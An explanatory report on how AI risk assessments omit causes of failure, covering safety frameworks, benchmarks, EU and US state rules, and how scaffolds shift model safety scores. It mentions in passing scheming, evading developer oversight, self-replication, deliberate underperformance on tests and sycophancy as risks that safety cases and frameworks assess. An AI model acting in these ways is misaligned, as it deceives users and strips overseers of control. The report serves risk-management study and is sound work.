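# What AI risk assessments leave out, and how to find the missing causes of failure

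## What an AI risk assessment is and how it can leave out a cause

An AI risk assessment is the process of identifying how an AI system could cause harm and judging how likely and severe that harm is. Companies that build the most capable models use these assessments to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Much of the method comes from older industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its logic to nuclear power and aerospace, and in particular to a 1975 study of reactor safety. That study broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller events, gave each event a probability, and combined the probabilities into one figure.

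This works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine fails. The list is much harder to write for general-purpose AI, because people use the same model for thousands of purposes in settings its developer never sees. A cause missing from the list adds nothing to the final figure, however likely it is.

### The steps

The general procedure is similar across fields. ISO, the international standards body, describes it in ISO 31000, its guidelines for managing any kind of risk (ISO, 2018). An organisation first defines the scope, including any "specific inclusions and exclusions", and decides how much risk it will accept. The assessment itself has three steps. Identification means finding and describing the risks. Analysis means working out how likely each risk is, what its consequences would be, and how well existing controls reduce it. Evaluation means comparing the result with the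 level of risk the organisation said it would accept and deciding what to do.

A company that wants an AI agent to answer its customers' email might limit the scope of its risk assessment to the agent and the mail account over one year of use. In the identification step, staff write down that the agent could send one customer's file to another. They then estimate how often that would happen and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the agent can also trigger refunds through the company's payment software, but nobody included that software in the scope, none of the later steps will add it, because each step works only from the results of the previous one.

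Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm; the risk depends on how probable and how severe the outcome is. To get from a hazard to a risk, assessors first lay out the causal steps from the hazard to the harm, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls scenario building. They then estimate the likelihood of the harm and the damage it would do.

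### The version AI developers use

AI developers mostly follow a shorter procedure. A company publishes a safety framework, a policy on which catastrophic risks it assesses and when it acts. For each risk, the framework includes a capability threshold, such as being able to meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Staff then run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would enable serious harm. If the results reach the threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or a pause in deployment.

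*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early statement of the approach behind these tests, observes that new abilities often surprise the people who trained the model. A developer could end up with a system skilled at deception, hacking or weapons design without having tried to build one, so someone needs to test for these abilities.

But a capability is a hazard in Khlaaf's sense. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources" and point out that a test shows whether an ability exists, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. That also depends on a person with a motive, a target and the target's defences. Many frameworks give little detail on these factors. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 14% for risk modelling and called for step-by-step causal pathways to harm.

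### Threat models and system boundaries

A threat model is the stated set of actors, components, events and causal paths through which the assessors expect harm to arise. The term comes from computer security. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that it implies a threat actor, whereas some AI risks have no clear one. Khlaaf distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. People who work on AI often use "threat model" for both, and this report uses that wider sense.

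The system boundary separates what an assessment examines from what it treats as outside or fixed. A failure is representable if someone can describe it using only the components and events in the threat model. For the email agent, "sends a file to the wrong customer" is representable, but "pays a refund twice because the payment software repeated a request" is not, because the threat model doesn't include payment software.

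Even a careful assessment can leave unclear what it covers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools, guardrails and scaffold (the program around a model that supplies prompts, loops and calls to other software). They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a research group or to a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Gmail.

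DeepMind's argument also rested on a threat model in which a misaligned AI needs two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the best humans, and situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The reviewers countered with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Both accidents happened without any stealth and needed only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls.

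An AI agent that made a change like either of those by mistake would cause severe harm, and a threat model that covers only scheming would not include such a mistake. DeepMind's safety case seems to have been about misalignment only, and leaving accidents to another document is legitimate if the authors state the exclusion. But the reviewers found the top-level claim very broad and could not tell whether it covered mistakes. They had little contact with the company, so internal documents may well settle some of these questions.

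### Three kinds of error

An assessment can go wrong about a cause of harm in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A *wrong probability* is the familiar kind of error, in which the assessors list a cause but misjudge how often it occurs. For example, they might estimate that the email agent misdirects one file in 50,000 when it actually misdirects one in 10,000.

A *fixed variable* is something that varies in the world but takes a single value in the assessment. Testers might use one scaffold, imagine one kind of user, or examine one checkpoint (a saved version of a model that its developer continues to train). DeepMind's testing schedule does something similar. According to the outside reviewers, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the corresponding danger level. But the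 company is also working to improve some of the same underlying abilities, because they make the product more useful.

An *absent variable* is one that the analysis omits entirely. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an example from physics. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Although they understood the relevant theory, their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

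Castle Bravo could also be described as a case of a fixed variable, with lithium-7's contribution held at zero. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but in practice a fixed value usually leaves a trace. A reader who sees the scaffold named in a test report may think to ask about other scaffolds, but has no such prompt when the variable is absent. Fixed and absent variables are both structural omissions: the cause is missing because the assessment has no variable for it, or only one value of it, not because anyone judged it unlikely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a similar distinction between uncertainty about input values and "completeness uncertainty", which comes from causes outside the analysis.

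More testing inside the boundary helps only with wrong probabilities. To see why, write the chance of a failure F as a sum over the scaffolds *s* that people actually use:

P(F) = Σ P(F | *s*) × P(*s*)

A test with one scaffold estimates one term of this sum. Say the testers give a model 300 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, they can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 straight failures, the bound drops to about 0.1%. Both bounds apply only to that model in that scaffold. If another scaffold would raise the success rate to 20%, even 30,000 failures in the first one would not reveal it. Testers with enough money can easily vary something they have held fixed, but they can't vary something missing from the assessment until someone thinks of it.

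### A worked example

Suppose a threat model contains two independent causes of a serious accident, with yearly probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%. A third independent cause, which the threat model lacks, has a yearly probability of 2%. The assessors compute the chance that at least one of their two causes occurs:

1 − (0.999 × 0.998) ≈ 0.3%

With the third cause included, the figure is:

1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.98) ≈ 2.3%

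So the true risk is between seven and eight times the reported one. Even if the assessors measured their two causes perfectly, they would still report 0.3%. Getting both wrong by a factor of two would put the estimate off by about 0.3 percentage points, while the omission puts it off by 2 points. If the company eliminated both modelled causes, it would report a risk of zero but still have a risk of 2% a year.

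Assuming that the causes are independent has little effect on the total. If they tended to occur together, the total would be somewhat lower, but it could not fall below the third cause's own 2%. The probability of the missing cause matters far more. If it were 0.01% instead of 2%, including it would raise the total only from 0.30% to 0.31%, a negligible change. Finding an omission in a threat model is therefore not by itself evidence that the estimate is badly wrong.

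Real assessors do not know whether a third cause exists. Ord and colleagues offer a formula for that position. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate supplies only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument A is sound. In the paper's example, a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The reader's probability of catastrophe should then be just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. In the accident example, the argument is flawed, so the reported 0.3% rests on a condition that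 doesn't hold.

Ord and colleagues concede that the correction need not go upwards in general, but when the published estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. There is also a more specific reason to expect an upward correction in AI assessments. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats capability tests as estimates of a lower bound on what a system can do, since a model may be able to do more than the testers got it to do. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, suggest that many current methods of modelling risk also produce lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of what could happen. Such figures can still help in comparing safeguards, but they are weak support for a claim that risk lies below some limit. An assessment can instead overstate the danger if it leaves out defences or assumes a better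 scaffold than most attackers have.

### Is safety a property of the model?

How much this matters for AI depends partly on an older dispute about what an assessor should examine. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety cannot be answered by examining the model alone. Its main example is phishing, the use of deceptive email to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model is not shown, so a model could refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write emails at all. A propagandist can also ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. On this view, the defences that work are mostly outside the model, in email scanners and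 lists of blocked addresses.

The safety engineering paper *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional "downstream" work, which assesses a system in its context of use, with the "upstream" work typical of frontier AI, which considers factors beyond any specific application. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, and compares going without them to declaring a self-driving car safe without mentioning roads or weather.

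The reply has two parts. First, a developer about to release a model can test what it controls, but it doesn't control the products that others will later build. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which mostly sides with the critics, reports that some scholars see assigning the job to developers and deployers as the only realistic option because they have the expertise and resources. Second, some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. If a model can run a whole cyberattack unaided, its developer can tell there is a problem without knowing who the customers will be. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) takes the middle position that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

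The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, say it applies less strongly to accidents, and accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also want testers to build strong attack pipelines to give early warning when AI can automate a complex attack.

People still disagree about how much a test result supports. If testers find a dangerous ability, the result matters well beyond the test, because others can copy the setup that produced it. A test that finds nothing is evidence only about the setup that was tried. The practical reply is therefore a good reason to test the model, but not a good reason to stop there. It also doesn't justify leaving causes off the list, since an organisation can list a cause it can't test, and ISO advises an organisation to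 identify risks "whether or not their sources are under its control".

Six parts are especially easy to leave out or treat as fixed: the scaffold around the model; the tools and other software an agent depends on; copies of the model that someone has fine-tuned (trained further on new data) or otherwise modified; several models or agents working together; use of the model inside the company that built it, often before release; and that company's incentives, which affect what its staff look for and report.

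## What company frameworks, benchmarks and laws cover

Company frameworks focus on what a model can do and cover the software and organisation around it much less. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, mentions all six of these parts in some form. New laws in California and New York explicitly cover use inside the company, but mostly let developers decide how to treat the rest.

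### What companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research group SaferAI published in December 2025, covers the twelve companies that promised a safety framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul and then published one. They range from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic. Lily Stelling and her colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for partially addressing it, and 100% for meeting it to the highest standard.

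Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so a good part of the shortfall comes from omitting commitments that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

A low total doesn't by itself show a structural omission, because companies also lose points for writing that they "may" do something or for not saying who makes a decision. But a few of the 65 criteria directly concern missing causes.

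None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for searching for risks that nobody has listed yet, for example through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of failures. Amazon and G42 wrote that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company committed to a process for finding them. Scores for monitoring after release were slightly better. Meta and Cohere got 50% for internal processes that could detect new kinds of risk, and Meta got 75% for its plan to add them to later assessments, but that plan takes effect only once a model could enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from start to finish.

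SaferAI also checked whether companies account for improvements made after a model's original training, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds. Microsoft promises to retest its models at least every six months for this reason, and it tied with Anthropic for the top score of 50%. Seven companies scored 10% or less. Ten scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes, such as more skilled attackers or a fall in the cost of drawing a dangerous ability out of a model, so most frameworks treat these conditions as fixed.

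Most companies also give little or no reason for leaving risks out. Cohere is more open, which lets readers challenge its reasoning. It excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, arguing that research on the subject is immature and often lacks clear threat models.

The median governance score was 20%, although a company that combined its peers' best commitments would score 75%. Most frameworks describe how the company decides whether to release a model, but far fewer give anyone the independence to challenge that decision. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic commits to outside reviews about once a year, but they cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

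These scores cover only written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper but gets no credit for it because SaferAI counted only what is in the framework. By contrast, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The near-zero scores on unknown risks therefore mean that companies have not promised to search for these risks, though some may do so anyway.

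The standard is also demanding. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and SaferAI calls its own criteria aspirational. Rankings depend heavily on what the raters count. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave them 20% and 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

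The scores apply only to particular versions of the companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force in November 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September of that year. Anthropic has since made large changes. It published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and version 3 of its main policy in February 2026, and its score of 34% applies to neither. The other scores also apply to 2025 versions, so anyone using one now should first check whether the company has revised its framework.

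### Capabilities and boundaries

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and finds a similar focus on the model. Like the EU Code, it distinguishes between a model's *capabilities* (what it can do), its *propensities* (what it tends to do) and its *affordances* (what its setting allows it to do, given things like the tools it can call and the amount of human oversight). According to the paper, many company frameworks focus on capabilities, such as helping with weapons or automating AI research, and on propensities, such as deliberately underperforming on tests. They treat affordances and the deployment setting less systematically.

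The email agent's double refund in the previous section, for example, came from an affordance, the agent's access to the payment software. The agent's capabilities are unremarkable and it has no tendency to cheat anyone, so tests of capabilities and propensities would give an assessor no reason to check that access.

Older industries decide what risk to accept by setting limits on harm itself. Under US aviation guidance, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards harder to justify, because they are no longer tied to a specific accident or attack.

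A second problem arises earlier, when a company sets the scope. Under established standards, an organisation defines the boundaries of its system and its own role, for example as producer or customer. With general-purpose AI these roles overlap. Google and Microsoft both build models and sell services that run on them, and a customer who fine-tunes a model is partly its producer. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is "no standardised way to enumerate dependencies or interface responsibilities" when setting the scope. They expect this to leave blind spots where components connect.

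Some researchers and government agencies have proposed an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components. For the email agent, a useful inventory would include the model and its version, the scaffold, the mail connector, the payment software with its rule for repeating requests, and the name of whoever is responsible for each. The last item is easy to forget. If the agent's developer and the payment company each assume that the other blocks duplicate refunds, neither will include that risk in its assessment.

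Ziosi and colleagues classify the neglect of affordances as a failure of implementation, meaning that there is broad agreement on what to do but companies aren't doing it. They classify the boundary problem as a challenge to established risk management itself. If they are right, developers could start listing affordances now, but somebody still has to work out a good method for drawing boundaries.

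The paper is a literature review and presents its list of problems as illustrative. It is not fully independent of the other documents in this section, because two of its authors also worked on two of them. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote the study of company frameworks, and Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the safety chapter of the EU Code.

### What public benchmarks test

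Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Many are public, so outsiders can count what is in them. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did this for six benchmarks and measured their contents against the EU Code's list of capabilities and propensities.

The researchers found 23 commonly used benchmarks in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They kept five whose questions might be relevant to the Code's categories and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for comparison, which gave them 194,955 questions in total. They checked a language model's labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions, then used the model to assign the questions to categories.

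On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, which means presenting false or unsupported information as fact. Another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, and the rest of the list accounted for about 7%. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, three capabilities that are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

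The choice of benchmarks explains much of this result. About nine in ten of the questions come from two of the six benchmarks, MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and BBQ (a test of social bias). A test of academic knowledge is unlikely to show whether a model can copy itself to another server. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, according to the paper's own table.

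Developers also run tests other than public benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes reported tests of hacking and weapons-related abilities. Some gave the model a flexible computing budget, and some reported whether it succeeded at least once in five attempts. OpenAI's framework tracks autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as separate categories. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rested on the model's lack of stealth, a capability close to evading oversight.

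So developers may still test for something that has a zero in this count. The paper concludes only that public benchmarks are not enough, on their own, to show that a developer has assessed the risks in the Code, and this conclusion is well supported. For the most serious risks, outsiders therefore depend largely on what developers choose to report about their private tests.

Prandi and colleagues describe affordances, which include the tools a model can use, as the third part of the Code's scheme, but they counted benchmark questions only for the first two parts. Even if a set of benchmarks covered every category in the study, the count would not show whether anyone had tested the model with the tools it will have in use.

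### What the EU, California and New York require

The safety chapter of the EU Code applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A company may comply with the AI Act in some way other than following the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties start in August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026.

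California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

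| Part | Company frameworks | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffold | Seven of twelve score 10% or less on accounting for scaffolds, fine-tuning and similar improvements | Tests must match the scaffold expected in use | Not mentioned |
| Tools and other software | Microsoft's regular retests take account of new tools | Access to tools is a possible source of risk; tests must match expected tools | Releasing a model for "combination with other software" counts as deployment |
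| Modified copies | Microsoft's retests also take account of fine-tuning | "Model" includes fine-tuned versions | A developer must report on a "substantially modified" version before or when it deploys it |
| Several models together | Assessments mostly test one model at a time | Interaction, collusion and conflict with other AI systems are possible sources of risk | Not mentioned |
| Use inside the developer | OpenAI has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Reports must describe internal uses; a full assessment is due only before market release | Frameworks must cover risk from internal use |
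| Incentives | Eight of twelve score zero for an executive risk officer | Staff who assess risk need suitable incentives and independence | Frameworks must describe internal governance |

The Code covers configurations most thoroughly. Its safety chapter formally concerns models, not whole AI systems, but under the preamble, developers should consider the system architecture, other software into which the model may be integrated, and the computing power available when it runs. The glossary defines "model" to include versions with different tools, fine-tuning and safeguards. In their evaluations, developers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in their scenarios and the setting in which they expect people to use the model. They must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, the commitment that SaferAI could not find in any company's framework.

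The Code also requires a developer to update its report to the EU's AI Office if further training, new tools or more computing power materially alter what a model can do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also be able to describe, on request, how the model fits into larger systems and how the software components feed into each other. Of everything in the three texts, this requirement is closest to the list of dependencies that Ziosi and colleagues found missing. But it covers only what the developer knows, and the Code sets no standard format for the description.

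AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the Code's attention to affordances as an advance on company practice, which seems right. The article also states that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. That claim now needs qualifying, since SaferAI credits Google DeepMind with covering all four, though it scored the company only 43% for how well it covers them.

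The Code requires developers to consider fewer factors when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four required risks, the developer must define tiers by the model's capabilities, and may also use propensities or risk estimates. Suppose a company connects an existing model to hospital or power-grid software without retraining it. The developer should record the new connection as a source of risk, but the model may stay in the same capability tier. The Code does require a safety margin for changes and for weaknesses in the tests. A careful developer could use this margin to account for the new connection, but another could describe the connection in its report and make the same decision as before.

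A related weakness is that a developer can skip independent outside evaluation for a model it considers "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and have no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. That list leaves out affordances. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher. These two conditions could catch a dangerous change in the model's setting, but only if the developer has thought of the scenario.

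The state laws are stronger than the Code on internal use. The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. Until then, the developer must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points, and these need not meet the Code's standards for elicitation. The developer must assess further if the results warrant it, and may use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Even so, a company could use a new model in its own research for months based on fairly simple automated tests.

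SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. The public doesn't see these summaries, because the statute provides for confidential submission and exempts them from public records requests, although Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes them as part of the published transparency report.

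SB 53 lets the developer choose how to assess scaffolds, tools and combinations of models. Gluck notes that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test. The developer also sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some causes. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An AI agent that mistakenly sent out a faulty update like CrowdStrike's in 2024 could do more than $1 billion in damage without doing any of these. On a plain reading, that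 accident would fall outside the definition, though a developer could still choose to assess it. The EU Code, by contrast, lists "risks of major accidents" among the examples that developers must draw on when they identify risks.

The RAISE Act has the same definition and therefore the same gap. Gluck compared the two laws before the governor signed New York's final text and found that they require essentially identical frameworks. In New York, unlike California, an incident report may state the limits of the developer's knowledge if an unaffiliated party has changed the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's regulator can also make rules for implementing the law, whereas California's agency can only recommend changes to a few definitions. New York may therefore be able to add some of the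 missing detail about scaffolds and tools without passing another law.

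## Scaffolding, the program around the model

A language model takes in text and produces text. The scaffold is the program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its output. It gives an AI agent most of its other abilities, such as running code, remembering last week's messages or checking its own draft. In recent experiments, switching scaffolds sometimes made no measurable difference and sometimes moved a score by more than 25 points. It also made some models safer and others less safe.

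### What happens to a request

Suppose a customer writes to the email agent from the earlier example: "You charged me twice. Please refund one payment."

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the company's instructions, the customer's message and perhaps some earlier emails. If it leaves out the order history, the model becomes less capable because it can't work out whether the customer is right. If it leaves out the rule that refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, the model can issue refunds as well as before but is less safe, because it will issue some that it shouldn't.

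The scaffolding then runs the model in a loop. In a standard design called ReAct, the model writes down its reasoning, chooses an action, reads the result and starts again. The loop lets the model correct its mistakes, so it can finish longer tasks. It also lets the model take many steps before a person looks at any of them.

The model acts by writing a request in a fixed format, which the scaffold carries out, in this case by calling the payment software. Without this step, the model could only describe a refund. Access to tools brings its own risks, but the scaffold can also block a call or hold it for approval. For example, ordinary code in the scaffold can enforce the $100 limit, whatever the model writes.

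For larger tasks, the scaffold may delegate parts of the work to separate calls of the same model or other models. This lets the system handle more material than fits into one prompt, but each call receives only what the scaffold passes on. If a call contains only the instruction to refund $90 to an account, the model has no way to detect that the customer already got the money back on Monday.

Finally, the scaffold combines the partial results, often by passing them to the model in one more call. That call might pick the best of several drafts, which makes the system more capable. It might also drop a warning that appeared in only one of the partial results.

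### Safety scores in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's V3.2 and Mistral's Large 2. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

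BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A third benchmark, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to agree with the user's stated opinions. "Safe" means something different in each benchmark, so the pooled figures are only a rough measure of safety.

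The first scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt's text. In the "multi-agent" scaffold, a second call to the same model criticised the first answer, which the model could then revise once. In the third scaffold, map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, and a last call combined the answers.

With direct access, 75.9% of answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct and 75.0% for the critic design. Both differences fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating two results as equivalent. With map-reduce, 68.6% of answers were safe, 7.3 points lower than with direct access, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

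The results for each benchmark vary much more. This table gives the change in safe answers compared with direct access, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

The critic design's near-zero average comes partly from a gain on TruthfulQA offsetting a loss on BBQ. The loss was concentrated on questions whose passage contains the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied only the review instructions. Mild instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2 to 22 points, and the models more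 often answered that the passage didn't settle the question. An assessor who records only that a scaffold has a critic would miss the effect of the critic's instructions.

#### Why map-reduce did worse

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but the map-reduce workers almost never received the choices. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, half of which started from a prompt with visible answer options. Those options reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers. The last call received the full question, but it had to choose an option using the workers' answers to other questions.

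Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of restoring them. Two smaller checks also suggest that the missing options lowered scores. Asking models to reason at greater length without splitting the question changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce program lost 28 points, while one built with the LangChain framework, whose workers saw the original question, lost 4.

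Much of the 7.3-point drop may therefore come from the way the scaffold changed the questions, which would make it weak evidence about the models' values. Anyone running such a pipeline would still get the worse answers. Gringras recommends checking which safety instructions reach each sub-call. In this experiment, the workers lost question content but still received keywords from the system instructions, so the traces show no wholesale loss of safety rules.

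#### Opposite effects on two models

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but two models' scores changed substantially in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of cases with direct access and in 32.2% under map-reduce. Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

The split may come from what each model copied into its sub-questions. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama's. Opus resisted only 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned them, compared with 46.0% when they didn't. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so this explanation still needs testing.

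#### How to read the 0.5%

The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Even if one of four configurations lowered the safe rate by 7.3 points everywhere and the others did nothing, scaffold choice would explain only about 0.5% of the variance, because most of the variation in yes-or-no outcomes lies between individual answers. Scaffold choice can also matter much more in individual cases than on average. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, for example, varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold.

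These results support testing each combination of model and scaffold that people will use, since neither the average result nor another model's result is a good guide. ReAct changed scores on three of the four benchmarks by less than a point, which is evidence against the stronger claim that putting a model in any scaffold makes its safety scores meaningless.

However, the ReAct result is weak evidence about agents with powerful tools, because the models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs and had no web access. Gringras also did not test dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Gringras discloses a conflict of interest in the method, since Opus 4.6 was the main model used to build the test software. Without Opus in the data, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points.

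### The same model in different scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the closest equivalent for capability. GAIA is a benchmark of general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI attempted 139 questions, and Starace planned three attempts per question in each scaffold. He compared ReAct with a scaffold that has separate planner, actor and rater roles, and with one that writes a full plan and then carries it out.

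On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 varied by only about 6 points across the three scaffolds. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so a developer can't assume the problem will disappear as models improve.

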